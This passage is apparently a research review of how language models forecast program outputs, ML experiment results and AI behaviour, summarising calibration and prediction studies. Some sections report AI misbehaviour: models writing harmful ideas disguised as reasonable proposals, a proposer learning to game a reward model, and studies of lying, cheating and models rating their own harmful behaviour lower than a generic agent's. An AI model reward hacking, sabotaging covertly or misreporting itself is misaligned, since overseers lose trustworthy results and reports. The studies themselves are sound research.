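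Token probabilities are also hard to interpret after a model has written out its reasoning. Once it has written "so the function returns 42", it will repeat 42 with a probability close to 100%, whether or not the reasoning was sound. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), Michael, BenShushan and colleagues found this problem on general knowledge and reasoning questions. In the three models they compared, token probabilities tended to be higher than the confidence the models stated, and slightly worse calibrated. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026), one measure based on token probabilities gave all 300 school mathematics problems a confidence between 0.802 and 0.818.

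### Confidence on questions about code

*Open the Oyster* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to output prediction. It tested six models on the 800 CRUXEval functions, asking for the output in one test and a possible input in another. It also used 3,152 questions from REval, a benchmark about what happens while a program runs. The models had to give each answer and their confidence in it, as a percentage, in the same reply.

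The table shows the average gap between confidence and outcome. DeepSeek-Chat is the V3 model, and DeepSeek-Reasoner is R1, which reasons in writing first.

| Model | Does this line run? | Value of a variable | Next line to run | Output (REval) | Input (CRUXEval) | Output (CRUXEval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 0.066 | 0.148 | 0.286 | 0.072 | 0.045 | 0.038 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 0.143 | 0.240 | 0.381 | 0.170 | 0.301 | 0.337 |
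| Qwen3-32B | 0.109 | 0.178 | 0.379 | 0.105 | 0.384 | 0.419 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.096 | 0.176 | 0.378 | 0.101 | 0.453 | 0.485 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.231 | 0.454 | 0.663 | 0.326 | 0.572 | 0.573 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.338 | 0.665 | 0.807 | 0.335 | 0.725 | 0.534 |

Wang and colleagues call this measure expected calibration error, but they average the absolute difference between confidence and outcome (1 or 0) over individual predictions, without sorting them into bins. On the ten made-up predictions this gives 0.39 instead of 0.15. It also rewards overconfidence in a model that is usually right. A model that is right 60% of the time would score 0.48 if it always stated 60% confidence and 0.40 if it always stated 100%, and lower scores are better. The Brier score correctly ranks 60% confidence as better, with 0.24 against 0.40.

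The gap fell by more than half from DeepSeek-Chat to DeepSeek-Reasoner on every test of predicting inputs or outputs. On CRUXEval outputs, it fell by almost 90%. The Brier score also fell there, from 0.257 to 0.017, so the improvement does not depend on the choice of measure.

However, DeepSeek-Reasoner was better calibrated than the older DeepSeek-Chat mainly because it got more answers right. A rough calculation from the published scores puts DeepSeek-Chat's average stated confidence on CRUXEval outputs at about 90% and its accuracy at about 66%. For DeepSeek-Reasoner, both figures are about 98%.

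DeepSeek-Reasoner made many more errors when predicting which line runs next, and it was also overconfident. By the same calculation, its average confidence was about 93% and its accuracy about 73%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much older model, stated about 95% confidence on this question and was right about 16% of the time.

### Asking the model again

Wang and colleagues tried two ways of having a model reassess an answer. In the first, they told the model to imagine that its answer was wrong, consider possible reasons, and state its confidence again. In the second, they showed the question and answer to a fresh copy of the model and presented the answer as somebody else's.

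Neither method helped reliably. Across the 36 combinations of model and task, the first method improved the Brier score in 16 and worsened it in 18. Six of the 16 improvements were for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was so overconfident that almost any reduction in its confidence would have helped. Qwen3-14B correctly predicted whether a line runs about 95% of the time, but after imagining that it was wrong, it lowered its average confidence to about 50%, and its Brier score worsened from 0.048 to 0.285. The fresh copy improved the score in 18 combinations and worsened it in the other 18.

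*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) gives some reason to expect a fresh copy to be less overconfident. It reports that models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer came from the user. The questions were multiple-choice and not about program outputs. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to zero when the user had supplied them and as high as 60% when the model had.

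### Platt scaling

If a model is overconfident in a consistent way, a simple formula can correct it afterwards. Platt scaling replaces the stated confidence p with

q = 1 / (1 + e^(−(A × p + B)))

where A and B are two numbers chosen to fit a set of predictions whose outcomes are already known. In the made-up example, A = 5.97 and B = −3.99 turn 90% into 80% and 60% into 40%, which are exactly the shares of right answers. A real test has to use separate data for fitting and scoring, so Wang and colleagues fitted the formula on four-fifths of the predictions and applied it to the rest, repeating this until they had covered them all.

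The next table shows what the formula does to the ten predictions.

| Measure | Stated confidence | After Platt scaling | 60% every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected calibration error | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.200 | 0.240 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| Average gap, as Wang and colleagues measure it | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

Scaling improves calibration but doesn't change the AUROC, because the predictions stay in the same order as long as A is positive. The last row shows why, in the study, scaling increased the average gap for DeepSeek-Chat's answers on whether a line runs from 0.143 to 0.181 even though the Brier score improved slightly.

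Scaling improved the Brier score for 28 of the 36 combinations and worsened it for four. DeepSeek-Chat's score fell from 0.257 to 0.202 for predicting CRUXEval outputs, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's fell from 0.764 to 0.136 for predicting the next line.

These gains came almost entirely from moving confidence toward each model's overall accuracy. After scaling, none of the six models had a Brier score on CRUXEval outputs more than about 11% better than that of a forecaster who states the model's average confidence for every answer. The models' stated confidence evidently contained little information about which predictions were wrong. Wang and colleagues warn that scaled confidences tend to bunch together, which makes it harder for a programmer to decide which outputs to check.

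Asking a follow-up question may add some of the missing information. DeepSeek-Reasoner's advantage over the constant forecaster on CRUXEval outputs grew from about 11% to about 27% when its confidence came from either of the two follow-up questions. This is weak evidence, because the model got 98% of the 800 outputs right and so made only about 17 errors.

Scaling can also fail when conditions change. *Evaluating Confidence-Gated Retrieval with Matched Trajectory Replay* (2026), which tested question answering rather than output prediction, fitted a similar correction to answers that models gave before looking anything up, then applied it to answers they gave after retrieving evidence. In the most confident group of these later answers from a Mistral model, stated confidence was 93% and accuracy was 79%, but the correction lowered confidence to 56%. A correction fitted to short programs could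 instead lower confidence too little on long ones.

Another approach is to train the model to state better percentages. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) did not test output prediction, but its training cut ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 while accuracy stayed at about 35%. The Brier score fell to 0.166, compared with about 0.23 for stating 35% on every answer. So the model had learned something about which answers were wrong, which Platt scaling cannot teach it.

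### Confidence before and during longer tasks

Other studies cover more models and longer tasks, but they ask models to write code or find information instead of predicting outputs. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python coding tasks before attempting it. They turned off written reasoning so that a model couldn't solve the task in hidden text before giving its percentage.

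Every model overestimated its success rate. Most could still tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance. Newer and larger models were generally no better at this, although Claude models improved with each step up in capability.

Barkan and colleagues then tested whether models learn from failure. They offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, paying one dollar for a success and charging one dollar for a failure, and chose the tasks so that the model could do about half of them. All the models remained overconfident even after seeing their failures, but Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to turn down about half of the contracts and made a profit. GPT-4.1 continued to accept too many and roughly broke even. The models' choices were reasonable given their stated chances of success, so their losses came mainly from bad estimates of those chances.

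Working through a task does not necessarily make a model's confidence more accurate either. When Barkan and colleagues asked models for their confidence again after every step of a software repair, all the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Reasoning models did no better than the others, in contrast to the DeepSeek result on code questions. In a repair, a model has to predict whether its change will pass tests it has not seen, and more reasoning may not improve that prediction.

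Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, followed confidence through long web searches. Five open models tried to answer hard research questions, using up to 80 searches and page visits, and stated their confidence at every step. Here is how they did halfway through and at the end:

| Point in the run | Average confidence | Runs that succeeded | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 77% | 31% | 0.46 | 0.60 |
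| End | 65% | 31% | 0.34 | 0.85 |

At both points the ECE equals average confidence minus the success rate. That can happen only if the models were overconfident or perfectly calibrated in every bin.

By the end, however, the models had become fairly good at ranking their runs by likelihood of success. Of the runs that ended with confidence below 80%, 95% failed, but these made up only 46% of all failures. Li and colleagues found that restarting runs that ended with low confidence worked better than intervening partway through.

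They attribute the poor ranking at halfway to changes of plan. In one of the three sets of questions, the agent dropped its line of search and tried another at least once in 87% of runs, so its earlier confidence referred to the one it dropped. Confidence at halfway was more informative on command-line tasks (AUROC 0.66 to 0.78), where actions leave lasting changes. Tracing a program is probably more like these tasks, since an early wrong value usually affects what follows.

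Even a model that suspects a failure may not be able to find it. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) tested whether six frontier models could identify the first mistake in long software-repair runs. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found it in 27% of runs, and Claude Opus 4.6 found it in 7%.

### Harder tasks and effort ratings

Overconfidence tends to grow with difficulty. Michael and colleagues showed this with a task whose difficulty they could vary without changing the type of question. They gave 11 models a person's sex and minimum age, then asked them to guess the age of death and estimate the chance that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables provided the real probability.

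When guesses had to be within one year of the correct answer, the models' average stated confidence was 34%, but only 10% of the guesses were close enough. On the easiest version, which allowed an error of up to 20 years, their average confidence was 80% and 92% of the guesses were close enough. Psychologists have found that people are also overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on easy ones. This pattern can arise without any bias toward optimism if confidence only loosely follows difficulty, because confidence then rises less than accuracy as tasks get easier.

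Reasoning models did much better on this test, with an average ECE of 0.04 compared with 0.15 for ordinary chat models. The reasoning models may have been able to work out the probabilities in writing.

*Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) found that difficulty affected overconfidence less on command-line tasks. Before starting, the large open model GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on an easier set of tasks and 15 on a harder one. The small model Qwen3.5-9B overestimated its own by 38 and 41 points. On one task, both models predicted an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts (81%) and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

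Asking a model about something other than its confidence may be a better way to tell when it is wrong. *Beyond Confidence* (Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on questions from 38 tasks, including mathematics, coding, science and reading. After each answer, the model rated its effort, its ability to do the task, its confidence and four other things from 1 to 10. The results are not specific to output prediction.

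A high effort rating was usually a better sign of a wrong answer than a low confidence rating. Using each model's most informative rating instead of its confidence raised AUROC by 7 to 10 points on average. This somewhat overstates the gain because the researchers picked that rating after seeing the results, but effort was most often the most informative. It was most useful on tasks that need several steps of reasoning, while confidence and ability worked better on tasks that require recalling facts.

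Effort ratings also helped models decide when not to answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28% of a set of hard questions right when it had to answer them all. When it could decline, it got 35% of the questions it answered right if it first considered its confidence, and 39% if it first considered the effort needed.

The effort needed to trace a program might be a good guide to a model's chance of predicting the output wrongly, because it depends partly on something the model can read in the code. For example, the models in Roy and colleagues' tests could often tell how many times a loop would run, which gives a model some basis for estimating its chance of a mistake. This idea still needs to be tested on programs.

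### Confidence and the length of a run

As of December 2026, no study appears to plot calibration against the number of steps a program runs. This is a serious gap because a model's confidence would have to fall sharply to match its accuracy on longer programs. Under the constant-error formula, a model with a step accuracy of 99.9% has a 90% chance of an error-free run at 100 steps, 37% at 1,000 and less than 1% at 5,000. If it stated 90% confidence every time, it would be well calibrated on 100-step programs but overconfident by about 89 percentage points on 5,000-step programs.

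The nearest evidence is mixed and concerns how calibration varies with the length of a model's written reasoning on other kinds of questions. In *Thinking Out Loud* (2025), models were both less accurate and less confident when they reasoned longer on science questions, so calibration got only slightly worse, and only in small models that wrote more than 10,000 tokens. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* found that a small model's calibration error rose with each further step of reasoning, while its confidence hardly changed. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that letting small models reason longer on trick questions could raise their confidence more than their accuracy.

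*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked only at questions that models got wrong at every level of reasoning effort. Going from low to high effort raised the calibration error by 7 points for OpenAI's o3-mini and 2 points for a Claude model. When every answer is wrong, the calibration error equals the average confidence, so the models became more confident in their wrong answers as they reasoned longer.

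None of this measures the effect of a longer computation. A model may write a lot because the program runs for many steps, or because the model is stuck on a short program.

The test of repeated work that Chen and colleagues recommend for accuracy would also work for confidence if researchers reported each run length separately. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) argues that a single score for confidence in agents mixes real foresight with the effects of difficulty and of how far the run has progressed. A single score would have the same problem with programs. A model that stated 90% for every short run and 30% for every long one could get a high AUROC overall, but its confidence would not show which of two predictions for runs of the same length was wrong.

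## Forecasting the results of machine-learning experiments

Training a neural network also involves running a program that is far too long to trace. Ten minutes of training on one graphics chip can take more than a quadrillion arithmetic operations. Yet researchers routinely guess whether a change to the code will improve the final score before running it. AI agents that run experiments have to make the same guess, because they can propose ideas much faster than they can test them.

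The predictor usually lacks some of the information that determines the score, because the training data rarely fit into a prompt and training often involves random numbers.

### Changes to eight Kaggle solutions

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) used eight past competitions from Kaggle, a website where people compete to train the most accurate model on a given dataset. The tasks included recognising dog breeds, predicting taxi fares and detecting toxic comments. For each task, the researchers chose a working solution that scored near the middle of the leaderboard. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 each proposed four changes to that solution, then two further changes to each of the four modified versions. This gave 12 ideas per model for each task, or 288 in total. The same models implemented their ideas and ran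 the training, with a limit of 15 minutes per run. The researchers dropped 19 ideas because of failed runs or unusable predictions, which left 269 to analyse.

The models were asked to write ideas, half to improve the score and half to worsen it while still looking like reasonable proposals. The ideas often had the opposite effect. Only 52% of the ideas Kimi K3 wrote to improve the score raised it.

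Five models then predicted the new score for each idea. They were given the task, the complete current code and its score, the idea, and the code diff, which lists the lines added and removed. Scores are on different scales for different tasks (error in taxi fares is in dollars, for example), so Bansal and colleagues divided each change in score by σ, the standard deviation of the actual changes on that task. A change of +1σ is an improvement about as large as the typical spread of results.

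### R² and slope

Bansal and colleagues plotted each idea as a point, with the actual change on the horizontal axis and the predicted change on the vertical axis. Perfect predictions would lie on the diagonal. They fitted a straight line to each model's points and reported two numbers.

R² measures how closely the points follow the line, from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for points exactly on it. It is the square of the correlation r between predicted and actual changes. The slope is the rise in the predicted change for each extra 1σ of actual change:

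slope = r × (spread of the predictions / spread of the actual changes)

If a model made all its predictions ten times larger, the slope would be ten times steeper but R² would stay the same. So R² measures how well a model separates better ideas from worse ones, while the slope also depends on the size of its predictions.

| Model | R² | Slope | Right direction | R² with the least reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
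| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 82% | 0.35 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 78% | 0.31 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.56 | 76% | 0.28 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 72% | little change |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 69% | little change |

All the figures except those in the last column come from the highest reasoning setting. About 43% of the ideas improved the score, so always predicting a drop would have been right at most 57% of the time. Many of the errors in direction were for changes smaller than 0.25σ, where the result may depend on how the data happened to be split.

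Accuracy varied greatly by task. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 on toxic comments and 0.39 on dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra ranged from 0.81 on a table of numerical data to 0.02 on classifying leaves. Each task has only about 34 ideas, so a few extreme results can change its R² considerably.

Asking for harmful ideas probably made the test easier than real research, where an agent normally chooses among ideas it expects to help. The harmful ideas widened the range of outcomes, which tends to raise R².

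Each idea was run only once, so nobody knows how much of the unexplained half is due to chance. In a side experiment, Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3 implemented the same 66 ideas, and their results were within 0.25σ of each other for 58 of them. That suggests chance was not the main cause, although programs that start from the same random seed share some random variation.

Bansal and colleagues also tested whether models are too optimistic about their own ideas. They compared each model's predictions for its own ideas with the other four models' predictions for the same ideas, after adjusting for each model's general optimism. Models rated their own ideas 0.01σ higher on average, with an uncertainty range of −0.06σ to +0.08σ, so there was no sign of self-preference.

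### Why the predictions look too small

Every slope is below 1. When the actual change was +2σ, Opus 5.5 predicted about +1.2σ on average and Kimi K3 about +0.5σ. Bansal and colleagues correctly conclude that the models underestimate large changes, but a good forecaster with partial information would also underestimate them.

Suppose an idea has two effects on the score, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The forecaster can work out one effect from the code but knows nothing about the other, so its best prediction is the effect it can see:

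| Visible effect | Hidden effect | Actual change | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

The slope is 0.5 because the forecaster predicts only half of each large change. Its predictions are still right on average. When it predicts +1, the actual change is +2 or 0, which averages +1. Doubling every prediction would raise the slope to 1 but also double the average squared error, making the forecasts no better than always predicting no change.

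R² is also 0.5 in this example. In general, if a forecaster always predicts the average outcome given what it knows, its slope on this kind of plot equals its R². All five models have slopes above their R², so their predictions are too large for how much they know. Dividing R² by the slope gives a rough estimate of the average actual change when a model predicts +1σ. The estimate is about 0.8σ for Opus 5.5 and 0.6σ for Kimi K3.

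The models therefore underestimate changes that turn out to be large, but their own predictions of large changes are too large. An agent choosing its next experiment has only the predictions, so it should expect a large predicted change to turn out somewhat smaller.

### How much a good guess is worth

Bansal and colleagues estimate that the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would capture about 70% of the best idea's gain over the average idea. They assume that predicted and actual changes follow bell curves with correlation r. The highest of ten predictions is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean prediction, so that idea's actual result is on average r × 1.54 standard deviations above the mean result. The best of the ten results is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The top-ranked idea therefore captures a share r of the best idea's gain, however many ideas there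 are. The correlation is 0.7 (√0.49) for Opus 5.5 and 0.36 for Kimi K3.

This lead is over the average idea, not the current solution. If the average idea lowers the score by 0.5σ and the best raises it by 1.5σ, the top-ranked idea would raise it by −0.5 + 0.7 × 2 = 0.9σ, which is 60% of the best idea's improvement. Most of the actual changes were close to zero and a few were very large, so a bell curve describes them only roughly.

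In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of selection inside a working agent. At each step, the agent wrote 15 candidate programs, and a language model chose one to run by comparing them in pairs. Over 20 tasks, the average score was 0.684 with random choices and 0.711 with the model's choices, on a scale where 1 matches the best published result. Running all 15 candidates at every step and keeping the best would have given 0.748, so the model's choices achieved about 42% of the possible gain over random choice. When the model could run small pilot experiments first, the score rose to 0.729, or 70% of the possible gain, but the model was then no longer predicting without running anything.

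### Predicting crashes as well as scores

A training program may also crash before it produces a score. In *MLE-World*, Ko, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to predict everything a program prints in the terminal, including error messages. They trained it on 497,056 programs that AI agents had written for 17 Kaggle tasks, along with the output of each run. More than half of the programs had crashed, and another 7% had run out of time.

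The model receives the code, the installed packages, a summary of the data and the time limit. It first names the type of error, if any, then writes the terminal output and the validation score, which the program computes on data that it did not train on. The researchers tested it on 1,700 new programs for the same 17 tasks:

| Method | Terminal output | Type of error | Score within 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
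| MLE-World | 77.9% | 86.4% | 78.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, without special training | 41.1% | 57.2% | 18.6% |
| Copying the result of the most similar training program | 28.0% | 41.1% | 55.6% |
| Giving the task's most common error and median score | – | 34.2% | 55.2% |

The first column uses a more lenient standard than exact match. For crashes, another language model judged whether the predicted and real outputs would lead a programmer to the same repair. For successful runs, the predicted and real main scores could differ by up to 15% and still count as a match.

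The 78.1% is less impressive given the last row, which shows that guessing a task's usual score is right more than half the time. MLE-World's advantage over copying is larger for crashes, where a difference of one line can matter. It recognised all 161 programs with a syntax error, which is visible in the code. It did worst on programs that ran out of time, getting only 46% of their outputs right, because it had to estimate how long the training would take.

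Ko and colleagues measured the model's confidence by the probability it gave to the first token, which names the type of error. Predictions with higher confidence were right more often. The researchers then had an agent rely on confident predictions and run the program only when confidence was low or the predicted score would be a new record. This saved 30% to 40% of the running time with no clear loss in the agent's final results. In a separate test, skipping runs at random led to similar results but took 5.5 hours of running time per trial, compared with 4.5 hours when the agent skipped them based on confidence.

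Most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding crashes. In another test, an agent wrote four programs at each of 153 points taken from earlier searches. A program picked at random beat 10.9% of the human competitors on average, with failures counting as zero. Picking at random among the programs that MLE-World predicted would work raised this to 16.4%, and picking the one with the best predicted score raised it only slightly further, to 17.1%. Running all four and keeping the best gave 19.8%.

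### Which of two ideas works better?

Earlier studies usually asked models to choose between two ideas. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, took pairs of competing methods from conference papers and asked models which one had performed better on most of the benchmarks. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 older pairs and let it consult earlier papers. It chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

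Models without this training scored close to 50%. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, but independent random guesses would score only 25%, because an answer counted only if the model was correct with the two ideas in both orders. These models may therefore have had some ability to predict the results.

The trained model was about as accurate when the older idea had won as when the newer one had. This matters because new methods usually beat old ones in published papers, so a model could do well by picking whichever idea seemed newer. The model also got 63.6% right on ideas from 35 unpublished projects. On 45 pairs about language processing, it scored 64.4%, and the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%. The gap is seven pairs, so the size of the model's lead is uncertain. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*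 (2026) applies a similar approach to much smaller models, using results from public leaderboards.

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models compare complete programs instead of descriptions in *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* Across 18,438 pairs of Kaggle solutions, DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better one 61.5% of the time and GPT-5.1 58.8%. Always picking the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time. Running both programs and comparing their validation scores identified the winner on the final test only 72.2% of the time, so the models' results are better than they look. Longer lists were harder, and when given five programs, DeepSeek put the best one first in 31% of cases, compared with 20% for guessing.

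Choosing the better of two ideas doesn't show how much better it is. An agent needs to know this when one idea takes an hour to test and the other takes a week. That is a good reason to ask for a numerical prediction, as Bansal and colleagues did.

### Similar experiments or reasoning about the code?

A model might predict a result because it knows how similar experiments turned out, or because it works out what the new code will do. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the two separately. They asked Claude Opus 5 to predict the effects of 160 changes to the training of a small language model, and measured how well its ranking matched the real one. With little reasoning and no records of earlier experiments, the rank correlation was 0.61. The highest reasoning setting raised it to 0.65, while adding the results of 320 earlier experiments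 to the prompt, still with little reasoning, raised it to 0.89. Across 13 models, the lowest score with records (0.64) was slightly higher than the highest score without them (0.62).

The records helped far more than extra reasoning did, but Claude did more than look up the closest match. With the same records, a simple formula that averages the results of the most similar past experiments reached a correlation of 0.78. When Wang and colleagues supplied only records from other training setups, the formula's correlation averaged 0.36 across five setups, while Claude's averaged 0.73 with those records and 0.63 without any.

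One case shows why the formula failed. Muon is an optimiser, a method for updating a network's weights during training. Variants of it had mostly helped in the other setups, so the formula predicted that one variant would improve a setup called Nanochat by 0.018. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made the result worse by 0.036. Claude, without any records, predicted that the change would make it worse by 0.035. It evidently took into account what the existing code did.

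Records of past experiments also become less useful as new ideas grow less similar to them. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models*, trained one model to propose experiments, using GPT-6 Sol's predictions as the reward. GPT-6 Sol had the results of 100 real experiments in its prompt. At first it picked the better of two proposals 72% of the time, but by the end of training this had fallen to 37%, below chance. The proposer had learned to propose ideas that GPT-6 Sol overrated. When Lin and colleagues regularly ran the highest-rated proposals and added the results to the prompt, accuracy stayed at 61% or higher.

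MLE-World was also less accurate on unfamiliar tasks. On three tasks missing from its training data, it predicted 53.3% of terminal outputs correctly, down from 77.9%, and 44.7% of scores, down from 78.1%. DeepSeek's share of correct outputs was about the same on these tasks (42.1%) as on the earlier ones, so the new tasks were probably not much harder in themselves. MLE-World still predicted their outputs better than DeepSeek did, perhaps because programs for different tasks load files and handle images in similar ways.

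The evidence on whether reasoning improves forecasts is mixed. Reasoning raised R² by 0.10 to 0.14 for the three best models in the Kaggle study, and it raised DeepSeek's accuracy on Zheng and colleagues' pairs from 55.9% to 61.3%. But in Wen and colleagues' study, GPT-4.1 scored 77% when trained to give the answer directly and only 48% when trained on its own written reasoning.

The code diff also helped the three best models in the Kaggle study, but most differences were within the margin of error. A description of the data and its first 20 rows helped only Opus 5.5. Zheng and colleagues found a clearer benefit from a written report on the data, which raised accuracy from 56.7% with the code alone to 61.3%. A report on the wrong data gave 56.8%, so the gain came from the report's content.

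The result of a Kaggle idea can depend heavily on the data. In one task, the program predicts whether a request for a free pizza on Reddit will succeed. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column called "giver_username_if_known". The name suggests that the column reveals the answer, since a request with a known giver has presumably succeeded. Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 2.96σ, and Kimi K3 predicted a loss. The actual gain was 2.75σ.

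The other idea was to make the penalty on large weights in a dog-breed classifier ten times as large. This penalty can keep a model from fitting accidental details of its training data, but if it is too strong, the model can't learn real differences. GPT-6 Astra proposed the change intending to make the score worse. Opus 5.5 predicted that the score would worsen by 1.29σ, but it improved by 1.00σ. The code shows the penalty's size but not the best size, which depends on the photographs.

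## Predicting what another AI model will do

The experiments on programs suggest a pessimistic argument about AI systems:

1. A language model is a program.
2. In general, getting a program's exact output means carrying out its computation.
3. Predictors do badly at long computations that they cannot run.
4. So nobody can reliably predict what a language model will do without running it.

An AI model consists of a long list of fixed numbers, called weights, and code that combines them with the prompt. If the prompt, settings and random numbers stay the same, the code gives the same answer, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding.

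The second premise is well supported but unproved. A model with 7 billion weights performs roughly 14 billion additions and multiplications for each token, so a 1,000-token answer takes about 14 trillion. No known shortcut produces the same text with far less computation. Small models can often predict a large model's next few tokens, and developers use this to speed up their systems, but the large model still has to check the predictions.

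The third premise holds in this case because no model could write out 14 trillion steps. In general, it is less true than it was in 2024, since the best models can now add thousand-digit numbers.

The problem with this argument is its conclusion, because the premises are about exact outputs and people who ask what a model will do usually want a less specific prediction. Language models also differ from most of the programs in the earlier experiments because they generate text partly at random and many now run as agents in environments that respond to their actions.

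### Coarse questions, random answers and changing surroundings

A user may only want to know whether a model will refuse a request. Thousands of different texts count as a refusal, and the predictor doesn't have to predict which one the model will write. Unlike a hash function, a language model also has a lot of large-scale regularity, because training pushes it to treat similar requests similarly.

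Still, a small change in the prompt can reverse the answer to a coarse question. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI investigator look for odd behaviour in models' answers and test possible causes by editing the prompts. In one case, the small open model Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script that contained this function:

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
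    return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

The call randomNum(10, 2) returns a whole number from 2 to 11, because the function generates a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9. It got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 after the investigator renamed the parameters to a and b.

Karvonen and colleagues turned such tests into yes-or-no questions about whether an edit would change how often a behaviour occurs. "Yes" meant a change of at least 50 percentage points and "no" a change of at most 15. They left out changes in between, which makes the questions easier. Claude Opus 4.8 answered the questions from the conversation alone, and then with each of three tools that describe a network's internal activations. None of the tools improved its predictions. Their descriptions usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour,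 but almost never a causal link between them.

Even someone who has the whole program can't predict a model's exact text without knowing the random numbers it uses. It therefore makes more sense to predict a rate, such as how often the model refuses. Running the model gives only an estimate of this rate. If the true rate is 80%, an estimate from ten runs will typically be off by about 13 points, so a predictor with errors of that size would be as useful as ten runs.

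Agents are harder to predict because what they do next depends on what a website returns, how a user replies or what other agents have done. Even a perfect copy of the model would not be enough to predict a long task, because the predictor would also need to know how those websites, users and agents will respond. Predicting a coarse feature of a single answer is easier than the pessimistic argument implies, but forecasting an agent's work over several hours may be harder.

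### When a model predicts itself

If the surest way to predict a model is to run it, a model should have an advantage in predicting itself, since it already contains the computation. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with questions about hypothetical prompts. For example, a model had to give the second character of what it would write after "Near the summits of Mount". If it would have written "Fuji", the correct reply was "u". The models had to reply without writing out their reasoning.

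Untrained models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples about the first. They tested both on new kinds of prompts:

| Model to predict | Accuracy of the model itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
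| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so the advantage can't come from one being more capable. The self-predictions also changed when the model's behaviour changed. Further training on 1,000 of Claude's answers altered how GPT-4o responded. GPT-4o then predicted its new behaviour with 35.4% accuracy and its old behaviour with 21.7%, although it hadn't been trained to predict the new behaviour.

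Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. Early layers would work out the answer ("Fuji"), and later layers would extract a property of it, such as its second letter ("u"). A forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so this could work for a one-word answer but not for a long text. Consistent with this, the models did no better than always guessing the most common answer when predicting the tone of a film review they would write, or the name of the main character in a story.

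The models also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether they would give in to pressure from a user. Llama predicted its own behavior with 74.5% accuracy, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

Others have questioned whether a model's advantage in predicting itself comes from anything like introspection. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues found that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and that a model's only advantage in predicting itself is that it is the most similar model. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of prompt edits on themselves and on each other. Each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. These results suggest that a forecaster can use a related model, or one with enough training on the target's behaviour,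 in place of the target.

#### What models report about their own habits

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict tendencies instead of single answers. They used nine sets of tests, on topics such as discrimination, lying under pressure and cheating on tasks. In one set, a user disputes the model's correct answers in many school and university subjects, and the researchers measure how often the model abandons them in each subject. The model then has to predict these rates. The table shows the average correlation between predicted and real rates.

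| Source of the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model, about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about AI agents in general, from the same description | 0.16 |
| The model, about itself, with a record of its past behaviour | 0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, about the model, with the same record | 0.28 |
| The model, about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
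| The model, about AI agents in general, with the exact questions | 0.28 |
| Average of other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

Asking a model about itself never produced better predictions than asking it about AI agents in general, and it introduced a bias. When Blandfort and Pawar gave models only a description, the models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic agent. Models similarly overestimate their own chances of success on a task.

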